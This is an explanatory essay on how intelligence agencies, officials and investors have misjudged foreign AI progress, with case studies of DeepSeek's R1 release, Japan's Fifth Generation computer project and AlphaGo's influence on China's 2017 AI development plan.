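# How governments and markets have misjudged foreign AI progress

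## What outsiders try to learn about a rival's AI

Governments and investors judge foreign rivals' artificial intelligence (AI) largely from outside, and they have misjudged it several times since the early 1980s. On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most AI models, fell about 17% because of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download a week earlier. Senior officials in both the outgoing Biden administration and the new Trump administration professed surprise, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article on the national security website The Cipher Brief.

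It is unclear what outsiders had not known. V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, had been out since December. Before OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its first reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), it told members of the National Security Council and others that it believed it was four to six months ahead. DeepSeek caught up five months later, as OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan recounted in a talk reported by The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI was right about the timing but had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

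### What shows when a company builds a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Developers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes, rather than writing its rules by hand. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which analysts often count in chip-hours. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

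Chips are the easiest part of a rival's AI programme for outsiders to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, so there are few places to watch. Large data centres are also hard to hide. One with hundreds of thousands of chips draws about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and even public satellite pictures show the transmission lines that serve industrial plants of that size. In June 2025 the intelligence firm Strider and an American think tank published the addresses and computing capacity of 207 AI data centres in China.

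Outsiders still don't know who owns many of the world's AI chips or where most of them are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Epoch had located the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it had looked only for big sites and a fuller search would find more. Satellites reliably pick out facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. A run of that size would fit in a building well below the satellite threshold, although one analyst said the company had at least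 20,000 chips of that generation.

Outsiders find it much harder to see what the chips are doing. A developer first collects and cleans a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips then process that data for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how the United States and China might check each other's work in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought it would probably be difficult to tell from power consumption what a determined state's chips were computing. They also preferred tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because several sites can now train one model together.

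After pre-training, the developer refines the base model by training it on smaller, chosen sets of examples and rewarding good answers. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this stage, called post-training, rises from about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. The size of a rival's largest training run is therefore a less reliable measure of its progress, more of which now comes from methods and specialised data that satellites cannot photograph. A developer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some researchers have improved models considerably with as few as 1,000 such examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation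 cannot by itself take a developer past the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can bring a rival close to the frontier faster than a count of the rival's chips would suggest.

When a developer releases a model, it decides how much outsiders can examine. If it offers the model through an app, or through an interface that other companies' software can call, outsiders can question the model and score its answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. Foreign testers can therefore learn the most about these open-weight models and the least about models that a company uses only in-house. Even open weights do not show what the training cost or which data went into it.

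Intelligence services can fill some of the gaps. For secret projects that break an agreement, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists methods including interviews with researchers and people close to them, signals intelligence, and financial intelligence that might reveal chip rentals or hiring. DeepSeek made no effort to hide, and for developers like that the paper suggests that open-source intelligence might be enough, using public material such as papers, company filings, news and commercial satellite images.

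### Capability, cost, timing and meaning

An assessor can be right about how good a rival's model is and wrong about almost everything else, so it helps to separate four judgements.

Once a model is released, anyone with access can test its capabilities, but the results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice, partly because some benchmarks are out of date and some models have trained on the test questions. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. By September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

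Outsiders want to know what a rival's model cost because the cost suggests how many others could build one like it, and whether export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models to foreign buyers) are having any effect. How useful a cost figure is depends on what it includes. The $5.6 million figure that made headlines in January 2025 was an estimate for the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek had priced the chip-hours as if it rented the chips, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* points out that this left out the cost of the thousands of chips the company had bought.

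The classic example of misjudging a rival's timing is the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, which was exploded in August 1949, at least five years before American intelligence had expected it (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*). In AI, analysts measure timing in months. They estimate the capability lag, the time between a leading country's model reaching some level of ability and a rival's model reaching it. OpenAI's "four to six months" was an estimate of this kind for all its competitors at once.

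Outsiders also try to work out what the news means, and they can disagree about it even when they accept the same test scores. A few days after the market fall, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations described two camps in *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments (Froman, 2025). The "downplayers" believed that DeepSeek had relied on a covert supply of advanced chips, and concluded that export controls worked and would continue to work. The "hypers" believed that it had coped with scarce computing power through real technical innovation, or had obtained chips despite the controls, and concluded that the controls were a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken them because many of the facts were still missing.

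### From collection to response

Intelligence scholars describe the path from an event abroad to a decision at home as a chain. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) describes the strategist Thomas Mahnken's version. A rival acts, and an intelligence service either collects evidence of the act or fails to. Analysts interpret the evidence, correctly or not. Decision-makers receive the interpretation and choose whether to act, and any action they take can help, make things worse or change nothing.

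The steps in dealing with a rival's AI are collection, estimate, warning and response. Collection brings in papers, prices, pictures and test results, and an estimate turns them into a judgement, preferably with a stated degree of confidence. A warning is an intelligence judgement that reaches decision-makers early enough for them to act. Davis's *Strategic Warning* distinguishes tactical warning, which aims to detect a specific threat in time to stop it, from strategic warning, which describes a danger more broadly so that officials can prepare. Strategic warning is more useful for AI. Knowing in mid-2024 that a Chinese company would probably match the best American reasoning models within months would have helped more than knowing R1's release date. Even a good estimate can lose force on its way to decision-makers because, as Copple notes, people outside the intelligence services often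 do not understand the difference between moderate and high confidence.

The response may be a new export rule, a research programme or a sale of shares. Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that whether a surprise counts as strategic depends partly on how policymakers choose to respond to it. The size of the response is therefore poor evidence of the size of the advance.

The chain can fail in three ways. First, the rival may have hidden the fact, so that outsiders could not reasonably have collected it. Before the war of October 1973, for example, Israel did not know that Egypt had dropped its usual doctrine of opening a war with a bombing campaign. In AI, most hidden facts are ordinary trade secrets, such as the make-up of the training data or the abilities of an unreleased model.

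The fact may instead have been available but overlooked, because nobody responsible for judging it gave it any weight. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek since 2023, and SemiAnalysis had published several pieces on its capabilities. Yet the newsletter From the New World reports that its writer never heard the company mentioned in Washington in 2024. It is easy to say afterwards that signs were missed, so a fair test is whether they stood out at the time. The signs listed by The Cipher Brief include a large office and a home city that subsidises compute, which would have pointed to many Chinese startups besides DeepSeek.

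People can also have the right facts and misread them. In 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian troops gather at the Suez Canal but took this for their yearly exercise, because its analysts believed Egypt would not attack before it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less from analysts who fail to detect the data. In judging foreign AI, Qian describes the habits of mistaking China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole landscape.

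The cause of a misjudgment matters because the remedies differ. More agents and satellites may uncover a hidden fact, while catching an overlooked one takes people who read Chinese technical papers and can reach officials. Neither remedy helps much when people misread the facts they have, and more information may only reinforce what they already believe. A single episode can also involve several failures, for example if officials overlook a rival's capability while the rival hides its costs. Ikani (2025) argues on similar grounds in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings range from full success to complete failure.

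### The assessors and the episodes

Six kinds of assessor recur:

- Intelligence agencies collect both secret and public material and publish little of what they conclude. In September 2026, unusually, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency publicly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models.
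- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models.
- Private evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI compare models on benchmarks and publish the results.
- Investors give their verdict in share prices, often before anyone has finished testing.
- Chinese ministries, with academic advisers, watch American models from the other side. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Claude and GPT could make it easier to find and exploit security flaws.

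| Date | Event | Who judged it from outside | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | Japan presents its plan for Fifth Generation computers | American government and industry | Announced plan |
| March 2016 and May 2017 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the Go champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie; China issues its national AI plan on 20 July 2017 | Chinese government | Public demonstration |
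| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; technology shares fall on 27 January | US officials, investors | Published papers, claimed costs |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos and withholds it from general release | Chinese ministries and academics | The developer's own account |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 | US government, private evaluators, investors | Benchmark scores, outside tests |

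## Announced plans: Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American response

Governments often publish plans for a new technology years before anyone can test a product, as China did for AI in 2017. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign scientists to a conference and presented a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason. Although MITI hid very little, many of the Americans and Britons who read the plan misjudged what would come of it.

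### What Japan planned

Engineers then counted computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips with ever more circuits. MITI wanted a fifth generation that would also work on a different principle. It had a political motive too. Japanese companies had caught up by following foreign designs, and the ministry now wanted to fund original research and accept the risks. This account of the project's origins comes from a history by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project, which Kahaner (1993) relayed from the US Navy's research office in Tokyo in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. A committee of about a hundred people met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to set the goals. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened on 14 April 1982 under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. It began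 with about 40 young researchers, most of them on three-year loans from Japan's electronics companies.

ICOT bet on logic programming and parallel machines. In a logic programming language such as Prolog, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of the steps the computer must follow, and the computer looks for a way to derive the answer. Given that Anna is Ben's parent, that Ben is Clara's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Anna is Clara's grandparent. ICOT hoped that a big enough store of such rules would let a machine translate, diagnose and advise. It also wanted about a thousand processors working at once, whereas conventional computers carried out one instruction after another. The two ideas seemed to fit together because different processors can try different rules at the same time.

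The plan called for a prototype that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences, or steps of deduction, per second. The best Prolog systems of the day managed 40,000, according to *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* by Warren, a British specialist in logic programming who assessed the results as the project ended. The plan's targets for applications included a translation system that would know 100,000 words, get 90% of its output right and cost at most 30% as much as human translators.

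Foreign reports of the budget were misleading. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) described a $450 million commitment from the Japanese government, but MITI had to negotiate each year's money with the Ministry of Finance. The project ran for 11 years and cost about 54 billion yen, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converted to $416.54 million. That figure is close to the announced sum only because the yen had risen. At the 1981 rate of roughly 220 yen to the dollar, $450 million was about 100 billion yen, so Japan spent little more than half the announced amount. A two-year follow-on project added 2.6 billion yen, which is why some histories give a total of 57 billion.

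The Fifth Generation project was not large by industry standards. IBM alone spent about 370 billion yen on research and development in 1982, nearly seven times what the project cost over its whole life.

### How Americans and Britons read the plan

The best-known case for alarm came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) made the argument in *The fifth generation*, an article in the magazine Creative Computing that followed their 1983 book of the same title. They wrote that wealth would come to depend on knowledge more than on land, labour or capital. Machines that could reason would multiply the output of professionals and clerks, and the knowledge that went into designing Japanese goods would make them better than anyone else's. The first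 country to build such machines would therefore gain leverage over many other industries. Japan had few natural resources and every reason to persist. It also had a plan, which the United States lacked, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought even partial success would put Japan far ahead.

Most of this concerned Japan's motives and the size of the potential reward, and little of it addressed whether ICOT could build the machines. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited in August 1982, they found forty researchers sharing a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals to a remote computer. They admitted that most American graduate students would have looked down on this equipment. They argued that the odds were better than they looked, citing Japan's newspaper circulation and its schoolchildren's results in mathematics.

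Other Americans were sceptical. In April 1983 the Daily News presented opposing views from Feigenbaum and Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician at New York University, in an article transcribed by rbielak in *Blast from the past*. Schwartz thought the Japanese goals unrealistic and said that artificial intelligence was possible "over the next couple of centuries". The article also gave the labour required as a reason for doubt. A specialist needed about an hour to extract one usable rule from a human expert, and the country had perhaps 50 to 100 people who could do it. One of Japan's ten-year targets was a consultation system with at least 10,000 rules, which at that rate would take one person about five years before any corrections, although the Japanese hoped to automate part of the work.

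John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, judged the plan's goals separately in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1983). He wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. He was much less sure that computers would move to the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years, because some of the goals, such as common-sense reasoning, depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. On a visit to ICOT, he had asked who was working on common sense, his own field, and learned that no one was.

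The American government had the same material, but a White House committee that discussed Japan's computer projects on 24 January 1983 disagreed too widely to reach a consensus. Two days later the Intelligence Community Staff, which coordinated the intelligence agencies, sent a memo, *Supercomputers* (1983), to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA. It asked how well the Japanese were likely to do and on what basis each agency thought so. These were the right questions, but the attached charts presented Japan's goals as "specifications", and much of their content came from the magazine BYTE and the newspaper Computerworld. The CIA has withheld the 26 pages that followed its covering note, so outsiders cannot tell whether its analysts did better than the press.

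Britain at first saw the project as a possible partnership. Japan invited the British to take part, and a mission of civil servants, academics and business people attended the October 1981 conference. The government chose to start its own programme instead.

### The programmes that followed

The largest American response came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. From 1983 to 1993, its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion on chips, computer architecture and AI software, more than twice as much as the Japanese project that had prompted it. The goal was machine intelligence within ten years, for military uses such as a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots.

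American computer and chip companies responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium they formed in 1982 and funded themselves. It set up in Austin, Texas, under Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, and operated until 2000. Britain's Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990 with a budget of £350 million, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. In 1987 the ICL Technical Journal, published by the British computer maker ICL, called the Japanese announcement "the trigger for a rush" of similar programmes.

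### What ICOT had built by 1992

ICOT presented its final results in June 1992 and closed the main project in March 1993. Its parallel machines met the project's central engineering target by exceeding 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the planned range. Warren called this an outstanding accomplishment, though he noted that inferences in ICOT's own language were somewhat less powerful than those in Prolog. ICOT had also written an operating system, a theorem prover, a legal reasoning program and tools for comparing proteins. Some of these programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, which was rare at the time.

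ICOT had not built a computer that could converse, learn and make decisions like a person, and its machines found no market. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, recalled that a committee MITI set up to assess the results rated them highly as research but judged that companies could not turn them into products within a few years. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, considered the project an outstanding scientific success but put its economic impact at "probably close to zero".

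One reason was the progress of ordinary computers. ICOT had designed special processors for logic programs, but by the time they were ready, mass-produced chips had caught up. Warren reported that commercial processors already equalled or beat ICOT's earlier workstations at running Prolog. Engineers on the follow-on project translated ICOT's language into C, a standard programming language, and by November 1993 a single off-the-shelf processor from the American company DEC could run it at 3.7 million inferences per second. Twenty-seven of these processors would have reached the 100 million target if they could have shared the work without loss of speed. Tick (1992), who had worked at ICOT, pointed out in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that Japanese companies had no experience of designing microprocessors when the project began.

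The approach also scaled badly. More processors made the machines faster, but people still had to supply the knowledge. Prolog had no way of running parts of a program in parallel, so ICOT replaced it with a new language, KL1. Programmers now had to specify which parts should run in parallel, and they lost Prolog's built-in search for solutions. Warren thought these changes made KL1 too low-level for most users and lost much of the original appeal of logic programming. He also thought the plan's fixed phases and hardware deadlines suited industrial development better than basic research, and seemed to have kept ICOT from changing direction.

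### An aim read as a forecast

Outsiders misread this project, in the first section's sense of the term. The alarmed readers had the plan, but they treated what MITI hoped to achieve by 1991 as a forecast of what it would achieve. No one overlooked the project, and very little about it was hidden. McCarthy noted in an earlier draft of his review that ICOT held open conferences in English, published an English-language journal and welcomed visitors.

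The plan itself contributed to the mistake. According to Bibel, who gave an invited lecture at the 1981 conference, the first report included a vision of machines that handle knowledge for political reasons, and the public took it for the project's final targets. A ministry that has to ask for money every year has good reason to make its goals sound ambitious. ICOT's director, Fuchi, was more modest. He told Creative Computing (1984) that the purpose was to develop basic technology and that anyone who wanted short-term benefits did not need a national project.

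The published goals included figures and dates and were worth reading, but readers needed to ask whether anyone already knew how to reach each target. Researchers broadly knew how to build a faster parallel machine, and ICOT delivered one, but nobody knew how to give a machine common sense. McCarthy made this distinction in 1983 using public facts and one visit, and later events supported him on both points.

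Even a correct forecast of ICOT's speed would have been little help in predicting Japan's position in the market, which also depended on what everyone else built in the meantime. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that information technology doubled in power every two years on average, and they took this as a reason for haste. At that rate, ordinary computers would become about 32 times as powerful in ten years, and any special-purpose Japanese machine would have to outperform them.

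It is harder to tell who believed the forecast and who merely found it useful. Feigenbaum seems to have believed it, since he expected his own field to dominate computing by the 1990s whatever the Japanese did, but he also led one of the groups that stood to gain from a national programme. McCarthy thought Western computer scientists were generally using the publicity to spur on their governments, often in apocalyptic language. He had interests of his own, since he wanted the money to go to researchers' own proposals and worked on the subject he said ICOT was neglecting. Evidently a person could also want the response without accepting the forecast behind it. Schwartz did not believe in the Japanese goals at all, yet the Daily News reported that he and Feigenbaum agreed that American research was fragmented and that the leading machines would probably be Japanese unless Americans got organised.

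### Whether the response was worth having anyway

Several of the scientists who evaluated the project thought the alarm had done good. Bibel regarded MCC, Alvey and the new European institutes as direct consequences of it, and believed they had all advanced information technology. Warren counted the stimulus to research around the world among the project's main successes. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the plan the project's most valuable result, because writing it had brought Japan's experts together, drawn in the best foreign knowledge and given industry a shared view of the future.

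These judges were already sympathetic. Bibel conceded that readers might think him biased, and Warren hoped that his group would collaborate with ICOT's successor. Their claim also depends on whether the new programmes achieved more than the same money would have if governments had spent it differently, and neither of them made that comparison. McCarthy had worried in 1983 that the hope of quick applications was already drawing too many American and British students away from basic research.

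The misreading also affected the form of the response. McCarthy had warned against a project in the style of the Apollo moon programme, which depended on engineers knowing from the start roughly how to reach their goal. DARPA nevertheless gave itself ten years to reach machine intelligence, the same period as the Japanese plan. In 1987 Schwartz, who had doubted the Japanese goals from the start, took charge of the DARPA office that ran the initiative and made deep cuts to its AI funding.

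## A public demonstration: AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

When Japan presented its Fifth Generation plan in 1981, foreigners had to judge machines that nobody had built yet. In March 2016, the Chinese government could watch a finished program, AlphaGo, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Sixteen months later, the government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The dates show only that the plan followed the match, though many writers hold that the match caused it. The plan then surprised officials in Washington.

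### The matches

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's stones. The rules are short, but the board allows more positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so a computer cannot win by checking every line of play.

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo. The program used two kinds of neural network, a policy network that proposed promising moves and a value network that estimated who was winning. A search procedure then explored the proposed moves several turns ahead and chose the one that led to the best results. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human experts, then had the program play against versions of itself and learn from the results.

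On 27 January 2016, DeepMind described AlphaGo's method in Nature and revealed that the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil the previous October. According to Quartz, as late as 2014 people did not expect a machine to reach the top level of Go for another decade.

Six weeks after the paper came out, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea in Seoul and won four games to one. More than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in all three games at Wuzhen in eastern China. Chinese state media covered the event at length, but censors banned websites from streaming it live. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, suggested that the ban may have been related to Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 and whose services China still blocked.

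### The plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, finished its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The drafters set three target dates, which appear as follows in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of four specialists in Chinese technology policy:

| By | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
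| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The last core figure was worth about $150 billion at the time. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, explained that the money targets measure gross output, meaning everything an industry sells to consumers and to other industries. He cited an estimate that China's AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. By that estimate, the core industry had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the first target, and then by only about 20% a year to meet the other two, including the 2030 goal that made the headlines.

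The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said the major developed countries were already treating it as a strategy for national power and security. It said China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It also acknowledged that China had produced no major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or high-end chips, and had far too few leading specialists. It ranked China second in the world for published papers and patents, and claimed a lead only in speech and image recognition.

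### The evidence that the matches caused it

Some accounts give AlphaGo a much larger role in China's plan than others. A Harvard Belfer Center essay traces the plan to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the Go champion's defeat, after which he set the targets. The Council on Foreign Relations called the Lee Sedol match China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into the space race. A more cautious Hoover Institution essay says that worry about Western AI, as demonstrated by AlphaGo, "catalyzed to some extent" the government's decision to back the field.

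Most of this rests on two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI and spoke anonymously to The New York Times in July 2017. They said the Go defeats had contributed to the government's ambitions. As Ding relays it, they described a Sputnik moment that made officials rethink their AI strategy at once. According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, the pair had helped shape the plan, so they were well placed to know. But Quartz, CNAS and Ding all took the story from the Times, so they do not confirm it independently.

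The phrase is better known from the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In an excerpt from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he recalled watching the Ke Jie match from his office in Beijing's technology district, where people took AlphaGo's victories as both a challenge and an inspiration. His account is good evidence of the mood among Chinese founders and investors, but about the government he notes only that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. If anything, that timing suggests the match did not prompt the plan, because the State Council finished the text six weeks after the match, and a programme that covers everything from chips and university degrees to pensions and courts takes longer than that to draft. Kai-Fu Lee's account of the match and the plan also doesn't mention any reaction by Xi, although the Belfer essay presents the story as a summary of his book.

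Chinese military writing gives firmer evidence that the match changed minds. In April 2016, a month after Lee Sedol's defeat, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission took part in a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. Kania, who studies the Chinese military, wrote that it usually learns from other countries' wars but that a game had shaped its thinking on AI. Some of its strategists concluded that programs could do the kind of analysis commanders do, and that fighting might one day move too fast for people to follow. But this evidence is about the military's view of future war, and the State Council's plan is mostly about the economy. Ding also dates the military's larger investment in AI to 2014, when the Pentagon announced a strategy of relying on new technology to stay ahead.

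Civilian scientists used AlphaGo to argue for government action on AI. *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* ("Suggestions for developing China's AI technology and industry"; Deng, 2016) opens with the 4–1 result and calls for a national AI plan designed from the top. Deng, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted China to build its own DARPA and an AI laboratory modeled on Los Alamos, where the United States developed the atomic bomb.

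### What was already under way

Deng could also cite policies that AlphaGo had not prompted. In May 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025, an industrial plan centred on smart manufacturing. In July it issued Internet Plus, a programme to spread internet technology through the economy, which already included support for leading AI companies. Both came before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Deng also reported that the heads of the search company Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had asked for a national AI strategy at the parliamentary sessions of March 2016, which opened before the first game in Seoul. The government published a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus that May, two months after the match, but the plan continued the previous summer's policy.

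The 2017 plan grew most directly out of the AI 2.0 project. On 1 September 2016 the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, convened an expert committee for the project. The science ministry had commissioned the academy to draft a strategy for leadership in AI by 2030, according to a Fudan University news item about one of the committee's members, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). The experts planned to organise the work around five kinds of AI: systems that learn from big data; groups of people or machines solving problems together; "cross-media" systems that combine text, images and sound; hybrids of human and machine intelligence; and unmanned vehicles and robots. All five appear in the 2017 plan under slightly different names.

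The target year and the research agenda existed almost nine months before Ke Jie played, so his defeat cannot have caused either. Public steps followed in early 2017. In February the government added AI 2.0 to its list of science "megaprojects", which come with substantial funding, and in March the prime minister's annual report mentioned artificial intelligence for the first time. Scientists who had worked on the plan later published a survey of Chinese AI that dates the plan to 2015–2030, according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020). They may have counted the earlier programmes as part of the plan, but a date range is weak evidence for that.

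The Lee Sedol match is harder to rule out as an influence, because the science ministry's commission became public about six months after it. The public record does not show what officials discussed in between. The record is consistent with the professors' account, but also with a government that was already moving from treating AI as one part of industrial policy to giving it a policy of its own. At most, it supports the conclusion that the match sped up a change already in progress, though outsiders cannot tell by how much, and gave advocates of that change a widely seen example.

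American policy was another influence. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, and a Foreign Policy article, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), tied the Chinese plan to them. Ding found some evidence for this link. Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped after the first report, though the year's biggest jump followed AlphaGo's victory. Researchers at the internet company Tencent and a government institute also wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in issuing a national strategy. But the first American report appeared in October, after the academy's committee had started work, so the reports may have affected the plan's contents but not the decision to write one. Ding also warned that Americans who see their own strategy behind Chinese decisions may be assuming that others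 think as they do.

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, looked for its causes inside China in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre saw it as a product of central planning, in which the leadership names the country's main problem and then works down through the smaller ones. Here the main problem was low productivity, and AI was the latest in a long line of technologies meant to help. He did not consider the plan a moonshot, since it had dozens of aims and little explanation of how to reach them. He also thought some passages were included to placate rival offices. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry had pushed for the plan because its influence was waning and AI gave it a new role. The plan did put the office responsible for carrying it out in that ministry, whereas the 2016 plan had divided the work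 among four agencies.

AlphaGo may still have influenced the plan. It would have been excellent publicity for a ministry seeking a larger role. Ding calls it a myth that Chinese AI policy began with the 2017 plan, but he still describes the Lee Sedol match as a turning point.

### What the Chinese government learned from a published result

DeepMind had hidden very little. Chinese scientists had read the Nature paper, and Deng also cited an earlier one from 2015, in which a DeepMind program matched or beat professional players at 29 of 49 Atari video games. But outsiders could not see how much AlphaGo had improved since October. Lee Sedol had studied the Fan Hui games and expected to win easily. By May 2017 outsiders had seen the improvement too. Around New Year a newer version had played leading professionals online under the name Master and won 60 games in a row, some of them against Ke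 Jie.

The officials were surprised for a different reason. AlphaGo relied on deep learning, a method of training many-layered neural networks. The method's strength was public knowledge, and the officials' own specialists took it seriously, but the officials gave it less weight until they saw it demonstrated in a game. In the first section's terms, they had overlooked a fact. They then had to decide what the result meant.

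A match against a strong opponent under fixed rules is good evidence of one ability, because it is hard to fake and the opponent is trying to win, but it is much weaker evidence of other abilities. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can easily practise against itself millions of times. A general has none of these advantages. Kania pointed out that AlphaGo was "narrow" AI, built for a single task, although she expected DeepMind's techniques to spread. The strategists who took the match as proof that machines could help to command an army therefore went well beyond the evidence, even if they eventually turn out to be right.

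The conclusion that China was behind had more support. A Chinese team had reportedly planned to challenge AlphaGo with its own program but did not manage to. But being behind in Go did not mean being behind in all of AI. Deng thought that Chinese groups working on speech and face recognition were in the same generation as their foreign rivals. The plan similarly claimed a lead in those fields while admitting weakness in theory and chips. Its detailed assessment was more careful than the "Sputnik moment" slogan.

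### How Americans read the plan

The plan should have surprised Washington less than it did, because Chinese scientists had talked about it in English for almost a year. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016) reported that in August 2016 Tan Tieniu, one of its vice presidents, publicly proposed a national AI plan for the next decade or longer that could give China a world-leading industry by 2025. Fudan published its news item a few days later. On 29 June 2017 Pan Yunhe, a member of the engineering academy, presented China's "new generation of AI" at a congress in Tianjin, which Liu (2017) covered for China Daily in *How does AI reshape the world?*

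A busy official could not fairly be expected to notice a university's announcement about its dean, but American specialists did. *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (Mozur and Markoff, 2017), published in The New York Times on 27 May, reported that experts widely believed China was only a step behind the United States. Nine days later, Kania described the AI 2.0 project and wrote that China's leaders wanted to overtake America. Anyone who followed the subject could have found these reports, so this was another case of overlooking public information.

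Many Americans then read too much into the plan. In the week of its release, the news site Axios reported it under the headline *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017). The following February, New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) criticized numerous unfounded reports that China had already passed the United States. As with Japan's Fifth Generation project, readers mistook a goal for a forecast, and some thought it had already been achieved.

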